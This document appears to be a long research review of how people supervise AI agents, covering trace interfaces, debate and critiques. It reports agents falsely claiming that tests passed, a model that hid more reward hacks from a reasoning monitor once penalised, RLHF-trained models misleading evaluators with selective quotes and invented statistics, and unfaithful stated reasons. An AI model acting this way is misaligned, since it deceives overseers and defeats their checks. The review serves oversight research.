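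The supervisors watched recordings of the agent, with its plan in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause the video, let it play if they approved, or skip the task if they disagreed. Pausing gave them as much time as they wanted. The study describes what made them step in, but not how many seconds they took.

People supervising the agent usually intervened at the first sign of something unexpected, such as the agent accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Otherwise they tended to accept what it did. When the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, they almost always examined the action before approving it.

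Tang and colleagues report that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. But that count includes four tasks in which everyone avoided it both ways, so people did better when supervising in ten tasks, equally well in four and worse in two. On average, 72% of people avoided the manipulation when they worked alone and 85% when they supervised.

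Some of this improvement probably came from the agent. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator had avoided the manipulation on 11 of the sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. On those five, an average of only 54% of supervisors avoided the manipulation, though this was still more than the 33% of people working alone. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the results for single tasks are very imprecise.

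| Sites where Operator had stopped to ask | Avoided alone | Avoided as supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that seemed compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |

People avoided more manipulation when supervising an agent than when working alone, but they noticed slightly less of it. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of solo tasks. Tang and colleagues attribute the greater avoidance to caution, since people often ended a task when the agent surprised them. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a lower criterion for stopping than greater sensitivity to manipulation. But every website contained a manipulative design, so we can't tell how often the same people would have stopped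 an agent on a website without one.

Following the agent also narrowed what people looked at. A person shopping alone would have to look at several products before choosing one, but four participants said they paid attention only to the product the agent selected, and two inspected only the browser tab it opened. One later went back to the website and realised that the bin bags the agent had chosen might be too small.

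The evidence on mental effort comes from interviews. Eight people described switching back and forth between the two panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product. Tang and colleagues argue that this guesswork left people with less attention for the website.

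Participants might not have had to guess if the agent had stated its reasons, but the study did not compare an agent that gave reasons with one that did not. A reason such as "I chose the cheapest product" would also not alert them to a box that the website had ticked in advance. Tang and colleagues propose marking on the page which sections the agent has read and which suspicious elements it has found or overlooked. This would combine an alert with an explanation and let the supervisor check the page without reading a separate account of the agent's plan. However, the marks could only cover what the agent or another program had detected.

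### Interrupting a coding agent

Usage data can show how people supervise agents in their own work over many months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on use of its coding agent, Claude Code, when the default settings required users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

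More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People who had used it for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while those with more experience did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise.

This is plausible, but it does not mean users have become more alert. Someone who approves every action can reject a bad one when the agent asks, so they have little reason to interrupt. Suppose all sessions have the same number of turns, and all users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they let the agent run. If the share of sessions without approvals rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, even though nobody's behaviour has changed within either kind of session.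 Users who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave early, and may give the agent different work.

The data also do not show whether the interruptions were correct. Claude itself classified the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had little to do with errors, such as the 7% in which users already had enough help to continue alone and the 5% in which they had changed their minds about what they wanted. The figures also exclude errors that nobody interrupted.

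The figures also can't show what explanations contributed, because users could have interrupted in response to a reason the agent gave, an odd command, a failed test or a long silence. To isolate the effect, an experimenter would have to give users runs with the same errors, show only some users the agent's reasons, and record whether they stopped each error before it did harm.

People may also intervene less when the agent's work improves. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. People may have had fewer mistakes to correct, but it's unclear from these averages whether they also missed more of the mistakes that remained.

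The agent often stopped by itself to ask a question, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops, clarified a vague request in 13%, and sought approval for an action in 11%.

Such a question is like a car's takeover request, except that the agent waits for the answer, so the user can read an explanation without losing time needed to prevent harm. But people may stop reading questions that come too often, as the decline among Anthropic's testers suggests. By mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point chosen a mode that skips permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

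Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. An agent that asks only when it is uncertain will also not ask when it is confident but wrong. Grigorev's agent gave a reason for running "terraform destroy" but expressed no doubt about the state file it had loaded.

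## Reviewing the traces of language-model agents

When an agent makes a wrong assumption without asking about it, its supervisor may have to find the mistake afterwards in the trace, the record of what the agent did and why. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people do this. Their three studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser on the user's behalf. Its trace has several layers:

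- a plan, which the user can edit before the agent starts
- a description of each action and the reason for it
- a summary of each group of actions
- a live view of the browser, and screenshots linked to the actions
- a final answer, with a short account of how the agent reached it

Most of an agent's trace has no bearing on whether its answer is right. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) reviewed 96 runs by web agents and marked the steps a person would need to see to check the answer. The agents took 12 steps on average, and only three were needed for checking. The others were mostly scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

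Many people don't read agents' traces closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40% of the software practitioners surveyed said they let agents run with little monitoring, while 31% reviewed changes step by step. Several interviewees skipped the agent's reasoning because it was too long or took too much attention.

### A guessed ticket price

In the first Magentic-UI study, 12 employees of a large technology company each gave the agent three tasks to do at the same time. One task was about a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, who planned to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. The agent had to work out how much they would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

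Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three users noticed this, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family did not live in Washington State, although residents could get different prices. Two users noticed that assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

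A guess like this is easy to miss because the steps around it make sense. Suppose an adult ticket costs $40, the two-year-old gets in free, and annual passes for the family cost $250. The prices here and in the table are invented.

| Prices used | Four visits | Saving with annual passes |
|---|---|---|
| Youth ticket at $30, the agent's guess | $440 | $190 |
| Youth ticket at $22, the real price | $408 | $158 |
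| Resident tickets at $30 and $17 | $308 | $58 |

The agent could report almost the same steps in all three cases: opening the aquarium's website, collecting the prices, multiplying by four and subtracting. The arithmetic is correct each time, so to find the error the supervisor has to check where each price came from and whether a different price should apply.

The other two tasks went better, with one wrong result in nine attempts at ordering a pizza and five in ten at collecting recipes. In most of the recipe failures, the agent had not scrolled down to a relevant section whose heading was visible on the page. This kind of error is hard to spot in a list of actions, which shows only what the agent did.

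The researchers chose tasks on which the agent sometimes failed, so these failure rates are a poor guide to its everyday reliability. Everyone also saw the same trace, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have done better or worse without it.

The right answer is not always obvious, either. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and the three people who noticed the guessed price disagreed about whether to replace it with the average, highest or weekend price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices unless the user had asked for something else.

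### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

The researchers then tried three shorter ways of presenting a trace. Twelve people took part, eight of whom had been in the first study. Each person judged three answers with each design, two wrong and one right, and could always open the full trace.

| Design | What it shows | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
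| Flowchart | The main actions in order | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 390 s |
| Citation | A short justification of the answer, with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

For the aquarium task, the specification could list the assumption that the family are not residents. The flowchart would leave this out because an assumption is not an action.

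This ranking of the designs is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Even if we treat every judgement as independent, the results are compatible with people catching anywhere from slightly fewer errors with the specification than with the flowchart to over 50 percentage points more. Each design had its own questions, so the errors may have been easier to find for some designs than for others. People also spent over two minutes longer on each answer with the specification, and the extra time may have helped them as much as the lists did.

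Six of the 12 participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." The mere presence of evidence reassured others.

A reasonable process is weak evidence that an agent's answer is right, because agents often follow a reasonable process to a wrong answer. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and its process looks reasonable for 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process lowers the chance of an error only from 50% to 47%. Suppose the supervisor instead looks for a web page that gives the youth price, and would find one for 95% of the right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones. Finding one lowers the chance of an error to 17%.

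Grigorev made much the same mistake when he accepted his agent's reason for running "terraform destroy".

Leaving out the process is not a good solution, however, because some participants found errors by noticing that the agent had skipped a step. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child, which the task required. People also found the specification hard to follow without an account of what the agent had done. They went back to the full trace eight times when using the specification, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations.

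### Linking requirements and assumptions to the trace

For their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Users could click a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if something contradicted it.

Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The effect sizes are in standard deviations, and the numbers of answers caught and rejected were calculated from the published averages.

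| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 | – |
| Right answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence in missed errors, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence in right answers accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

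The new interface did not help people catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from a drop in needless rejections, from two to none. If a missed error counts as 10 and a needless rejection as 1, the total harm falls only from 112 to 110. The vehicle experiments showed the same pattern with far more data.

The sample is too small to rule out an effect of the interface on missed errors. With 24 wrong answers per display, the true catch rate could be almost 30 percentage points higher or lower with the new interface than with the ordinary trace. Even if all the judgements were independent, an experiment would need about 140 wrong answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54% to 70%. The time saving is also uncertain, because its interval includes a small slowdown.

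The rise in confidence when people missed an error is somewhat better supported, although its interval only just excludes zero and the researchers made several comparisons. The rise matters because supervisors may use their doubts to decide which answers to check again. With the ordinary trace, people were less confident about the wrong answers they had accepted (3.64) than about the right ones (5.05), so rechecking the doubtful cases would have caught some errors. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both (4.82 and 4.71), so their doubts no longer helped identify the errors. Each average for missed errors comes from only 11 judgements, so a larger study should test this result.

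The green ticks may be part of the cause, because they looked like independent checks but only repeated the agent's claims. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it.

The checklist also did not eliminate the reasonable-process error. One participant accepted incorrect results because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. People often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

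The study may have made the two displays look more alike than they would be in everyday use. Participants were free to use the web, and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in daily life, especially when little was at stake.

### Opening the evidence

The HANSEL system lets people check an agent's answer against the web pages that led to it. A language model selects the pages, and the system reopens them as the agent left them, with the same filters and search terms, and highlights the relevant parts. If the agent looked for flats in Highland Park when the user had asked for Detroit, the user can see the wrong location in the search box and correct it there.

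Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL with 14 people, who each reviewed eight answers, four of them wrong. Participants used HANSEL for half of the answers and ordinary links to the pages the agent had visited for the rest. They had access to the full list of the agent's steps in both cases.

| | Ordinary links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |
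| Correct final answer when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Time taken when the final answer was correct | 168 s | 130 s |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

People who doubted a wrong answer scored only if they found the right one, so these figures don't show exactly how many errors they noticed. HANSEL clearly saved time and effort (p < .001 for time), but the gain in accuracy could be due to chance (p = .29). The estimate is compatible with odds of a correct answer from about half to seven times those with the links.

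According to the cost-benefit account of overreliance, people should catch more errors when checking is easier. The HANSEL study may not have been a fair test of this, because Zhang and colleagues told participants to submit correct answers and watched them work. Easier checking mainly saves time for people who would check anyway. The benefit could be larger for someone at home who otherwise wouldn't check at all.

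Confidence rose much more than accuracy, as it had in the final Magentic-UI study. The published averages combine right and wrong answers, so some of the extra confidence may have been justified. But some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether it had taken them correctly.

HANSEL may also leave out a page that would have contradicted the agent's answer, because the language model selects the pages that led to the answer and omits abandoned searches. The model also missed about 14% of the pages that the researchers considered necessary.

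### The agent's own final report

A person who reads only the final report relies on the agent to decide what to mention. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such reports with records of what coding agents did in 5,851 sessions from real developers. The software around the agent keeps these records automatically.

On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the agents' actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so most actions were bound to be missing. The figure also compares only the last message of a session with all of the agent's actions in that session. An agent may have reported some of its work in earlier messages, so the figure probably understates how much the developers were told.

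The reports' claims are a bigger concern than their omissions. About a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as a bug being fixed. In one session the agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had searched the test files without running them. In another it reported creating a request to merge its code, but it had only inspected a run of the project's automated checks and read some workflow files.

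It is unclear how common such false reports are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to check claims against the records, but its verdicts matched a human reader's only 56% of the time and usually erred toward leniency. The researchers drew no conclusions from these verdicts.

They also found that when an agent kept to its plan, its report tended to match what it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead of the agent's actions (a correlation of 0.55). The measure is crude because it compares only the order of six broad types of action, such as reading and editing files, and it cannot show why this happened. But if the finding is right, a supervisor who compares the report with the plan may see them agree in the very sessions where the agent did something else.

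No one in this study read the reports to look for errors, so the study shows what information the reports contain but not how developers would respond to them.

### Errors that pass the tests

Programmers can run an agent's code, which should make it easier to check than a guessed ticket price. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that one rule of thumb among developers was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

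Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, show how badly that rule can fail. They had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. It had a visible failure in two others, where it failed the required tests and came with a comment pointing out the problem. It had a silent defect in the last two, where it passed the tests. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

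People fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it.

They had not simply skipped the checking, as the number of tasks that reached each stage shows:

| Stage | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
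| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(People fixed the remaining two defects without going through all of these stages.)

The largest drop-off was between people who checked anything and those who checked something relevant. In one task, the agent had to add up customers' charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code would probably not reveal the error. Testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero and the program would return $50. Some people produced evidence like this but misread it.

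Skill and effort both affected whether people fixed the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code. The share of people who fixed the defect also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

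Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task had come between the failure and the defect (p = .046). The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, people fixed silent defects at about the same rate after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). The low rate after a correct task therefore explains at least as much of the contrast as any benefit from the failure does.

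If the effect is real, it is a problem for people supervising reliable agents, whose visible failures are usually followed by a long run of correct work. It would also fit the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare.

The experiment varied whether people saw a failure, not what the agent explained, so it cannot show whether a better explanation would have helped. The stages do suggest what a better explanation would need to do: "All tests passed" encourages people to stop checking, while "No test covers refunds" would show them what to try next. The paper also does not report how often people needlessly changed correct code, so we cannot tell whether those who fixed more defects were better at recognising them or just more suspicious.

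### Approving the plan in advance

Supervisors could avoid some of this work by discussing the plan before the agent starts. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, however, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found that involving users in planning did not help them trust the agent appropriately. Someone who has helped write a plan may know what the agent is meant to do without knowing whether it will do it well.

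Planning may still prevent errors. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, in a study with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at intervening to the same extent once such an action was visible. Whether people stepped in seemed to depend partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

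A supervisor with a good plan may therefore intervene less because there is less to correct. That is an improvement, but it doesn't make her better at catching the remaining errors. Cognitive forcing may not help her catch them either. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested it on AI plans for writing tasks and found that people generally judged the work less accurately when it contained planted errors than when it did not.

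Some errors arise only during the work, so reviewing the plan cannot catch them. A plan for the aquarium task would say "find the youth ticket price", and anyone would approve that. The agent decided to guess the price only after failing to find it. It could ask the user at every such point, but people would soon tire of answering.

Agents also routinely depart from their plans. In the sessions studied by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, agents that stated a plan left an average of 28% of it undone. These departures did not predict whether developers later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.74 to 1.35). Developers may have overlooked some bad code, but the result suggests that departing from the plan is not in itself a sign of error. A supervisor who stopped an agent each time it left the plan would probably often intervene needlessly.

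### Testing explanations on more people

Language models can write explanations that help people, at least for single answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the Law School Admission Test with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They got 48.5% of the questions right when they saw only the model's answer and 72.5% when they also saw its explanation. With explanations, they accepted 89% of the model's right answers and correctly answered 47.5% of the questions it got wrong. Both rates were the highest for any kind of support in the experiment.

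This result conflicts with the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations on the same kind of question made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. The result also doesn't show that a longer trace would help, because a logic question contains everything the reader needs to test the argument, while checking the price of an aquarium ticket means finding it on a website. Even with the explanations, people failed to recover from more than half of the model's mistakes.

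A good test of traces would show people the same agent runs with different explanations and include enough right and wrong answers to measure missed errors and needless rejections separately. It should also ask people where the error is. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) plants errors in some of a model's reasoning and asks people to pick the faulty step, say there is no error, or say they cannot tell. A person who rejects a trace out of general suspicion will often pick the wrong step, so the answers help to separate suspicion from understanding.

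## What follows for supervising AI systems that people cannot fully check

People who review an agent's trace can often settle a doubt by looking up a ticket price or running the code. Scalable oversight is the name for methods of supervising AI systems when people can't check the work unaided because it is too hard or there is too much of it. Suppose a hospital manager who is not a pharmacologist asks an agent to read 400 studies of a drug and recommend a dose. She has no time to read the studies, so most of what she knows about the recommendation comes from the agent.

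*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the problem as a function f that gives the right answer to each question and is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. Some of these questions are still easy to supervise because the AI can give a short proof of its answer, such as a route drawn through a maze. No such proof exists for the drug dose. The manager could confirm that every cited study is real and still not know whether the agent had ignored others that contradicted them.

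She may also never find out whether she was right to accept the recommendation, which makes it hard to learn whom to believe. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people received helpful or misleading hints. When they found out after each question whether they had been right, their reliance on misleading hints fell from 29% to 4%, while their reliance on helpful ones hardly changed (32% to 28%). Without this feedback, reliance on either kind of hint showed no clear trend.

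### Three ways an account can fail

The report could mislead the manager by omission, even if everything in it is true. For example, 60 of the 400 files might not have opened, and the agent might have carried on with the other 340 without mentioning it.

The report could also misrepresent how the agent reached its answer, even if the answer is correct. The agent might copy the dose from an old guideline, look for supporting trials afterwards, and then write that it chose the dose because the largest trials support it.

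Finally, training may have shaped the report to win approval. If earlier managers gave higher ratings to reports with precise statistics and no reservations, the agent may have learned to write that way whether or not the evidence justified it. This is the hardest failure for the manager to notice, because training has strengthened the features that would normally reassure her.

### Shortcuts that disappear from the reasoning

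Developers often let a model write out its reasoning before it answers, and they can check that reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during the run. But signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

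If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the change for every 100 shortcuts at the start would look like this:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A supervisor who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts, when it was taking more and hiding four times as many. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. The finding comes from one small run that Google did not use for any released model, and the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

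Visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record in general, according to the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models, summarised in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Answers trained to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

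In the question-answering task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a story, with help from a model that picked one and argued for it. The stories were about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), too long to read carefully in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

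| Task and training reward | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often in all three settings. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. More frequent approval cannot explain that by itself, because the question-answering model was right about half the time, so approving everything would have been wrong only about half the time. The arguments must have led people towards the wrong answers.

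The evaluators were no less careful after the model was trained. Those answering questions used the full three minutes with both versions of the model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently, and it quoted selectively from the story or made up convincing statistics.

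Wrong programs from the trained model often passed every test the students wrote. In one example, such a program passed only 27% of the dataset's own tests. The earlier model's wrong program passed 58% of them but failed the first test a student tried. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which led the students to rely on tests.

Later work has cast doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short during training that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was never given the story, so it had no way to reward an argument for being right rather than for sounding good.

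Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model, the full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with staying at around 50% in the original. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely rose, but unlike in the original, it did not fall as the reward increased. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but perhaps not why accuracy fell in the original.

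Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. The programming result may have a similar problem, since the code also cut off about a third of the programming tasks, but nobody has rerun that experiment. We can still conclude from the original study that people who cannot fully check an answer may approve many more wrong ones when the arguments improve. The study is much weaker evidence that ordinary training causes this. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

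### When the stated reason is not the real one

The re-examination also revealed a clear case of unfaithful reasoning. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. It still wrote an argument about the story each time, but the story cannot have been the reason for the choice.

Someone who read a single answer could not notice this pattern, but it is obvious in a list of 100 answers, even to a person who has read none of the stories. So a supervisor who cannot judge individual answers may still be able to test whether the stated reasons affect the agent's answers. For example, the hospital manager could swap the order in which the agent receives two candidate doses, or remove the trials listed as decisive in its explanation, and see whether its recommendation changes.

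Fok and Weld say an explanation doesn't need to be faithful if people can use it to verify the answer. The manager can't verify the dose, so she has to treat the report as evidence of how carefully the agent worked. If the agent wrote its reasons after choosing the dose, they aren't evidence of its care.

Hiding the reasoning from the grader, as in Google's comparison run, removes one pressure on the model to disguise it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) argues that training can still favour motivated reasoning, even when the reward does not evaluate the reasoning directly. If a model rationalises a shortcut that earns reward, the reward also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. This argument is theoretical and does not show how often this happens.

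### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI models defend different answers and a person decides between them. Each debater is meant to expose the other's omissions and false claims, so the judge does not have to find them alone. Irving and others proposed this method in 2018 on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Debate could let a weak judge settle a hard question. Suppose one debater claims that White can force a win from a certain position in a board game. A full proof would have to cover every possible reply by Black, which could mean billions of positions. In a debate, the opponent picks the reply it considers strongest, the first debater answers it, and they continue along that single line until the game ends. The judge only has to see who won. If the claim is false, a good opponent can always find a reply that keeps White from winning.

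This guarantee holds only if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge can recognise the final position. Questions about drugs or software rarely end in anything as clear as a finished game. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of methods for controlling agents, notes that the judge in a debate assesses the arguments, not the underlying task, and describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical.

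*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large test with people. It includes 507 human judgements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, participants judged whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only concerned exploratory research. People who believe that supersonic airliners never existed tend to pick the second answer, which is wrong. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief of this kind.

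Each person chose an answer, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two answers over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In a comparison condition called consultancy, the judge questioned a single model that argued for an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
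| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% after the debate, 62.2% after the discussion |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% after the debate, 57.1% after the discussion |

The gain in the first row, from 38 to 53 of 92 people, is statistically significant (p = 0.028) but probably overstates the benefit. This group happened to start well below chance, so its accuracy would have risen towards 50% even if the debate had only made people guess again. Final accuracy was about 9 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, with a rough range from 6 points lower to 24 points higher.

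Carro and colleagues also had data from people who read a debate before discussing it with others. When they pooled these people with the first group, 61% were right after the debate. This is better than guessing, so the benefit seems real but modest.

The judges' confidence was informative, however. Just over a quarter of the pooled judges were at least 85% confident after the debate, and 75% of those were right. This is encouraging, because people who read agents' traces sometimes became more confident without catching more errors. A supervisor could accept the confident judgements and send the rest to an expert, although a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

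Voting also helped. When the researchers combined people's separate answers into votes weighted by confidence, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Letting people talk to one another added nothing, so paying several people to judge independently may be better than paying them to meet.

In an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging disputed claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time with a debate. Language models imitating people with similar backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. But in the newer experiments, replacing human judges with weaker models looks risky. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068), and Gemma-3-4B's, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

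### What debate should be compared with

In these consultancy experiments, the researchers assigned the model its answer, so it argued for the wrong one about as often as the right one. Real advisers argue for the answer they consider best, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls open consultancy. The paper reports two human studies in which simple ways of assisting judges brought no overall advantage. Its researchers said they knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

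Whether debate helps can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose an honest model is right on 90% of questions like those in the debate study. Someone who accepts its answers will also be right 90% of the time. A judge who relies on debate instead, and does as well as the people in that study, will be right only about 60% of the time.

Debate is meant for a different situation, in which the model may have a reason to give a wrong answer and the supervisor cannot tell when. If the model deliberately gave wrong answers to 10 of 100 important questions, a supervisor who accepted every answer would miss all 10 errors. A debate judge might catch about 60% of the errors (six) but would also reject about 40% of the right answers (36). Debate would therefore be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least six times as much harm as a needless intervention. A supervisor could reduce the harm from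 needless interventions by using the judge's verdict to choose which answers an expert should check, instead of rejecting answers outright.

The advantage may also shrink as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with four games in which debate succeeded more often than the other methods tested for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system. Every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

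### Critiques by a second model

Another option is to have a second model read the agent's answer and list possible faults for the supervisor to weigh. This requires less work than a debate because the agent does not reply. It also gives the supervisor specific things to check, much as RoboLeader's short reasons showed people which message to remember.

A critique adds more when the critic and the supervisor miss different errors. Suppose a supervisor misses half of all errors and a critic misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, only 15% of errors get past both. If the supervisor would also miss everything the critic misses, 30% do. A critic built from the same model as the agent could miss even more, because the flaws that led the agent to make a mistake may also keep the critic from detecting it.

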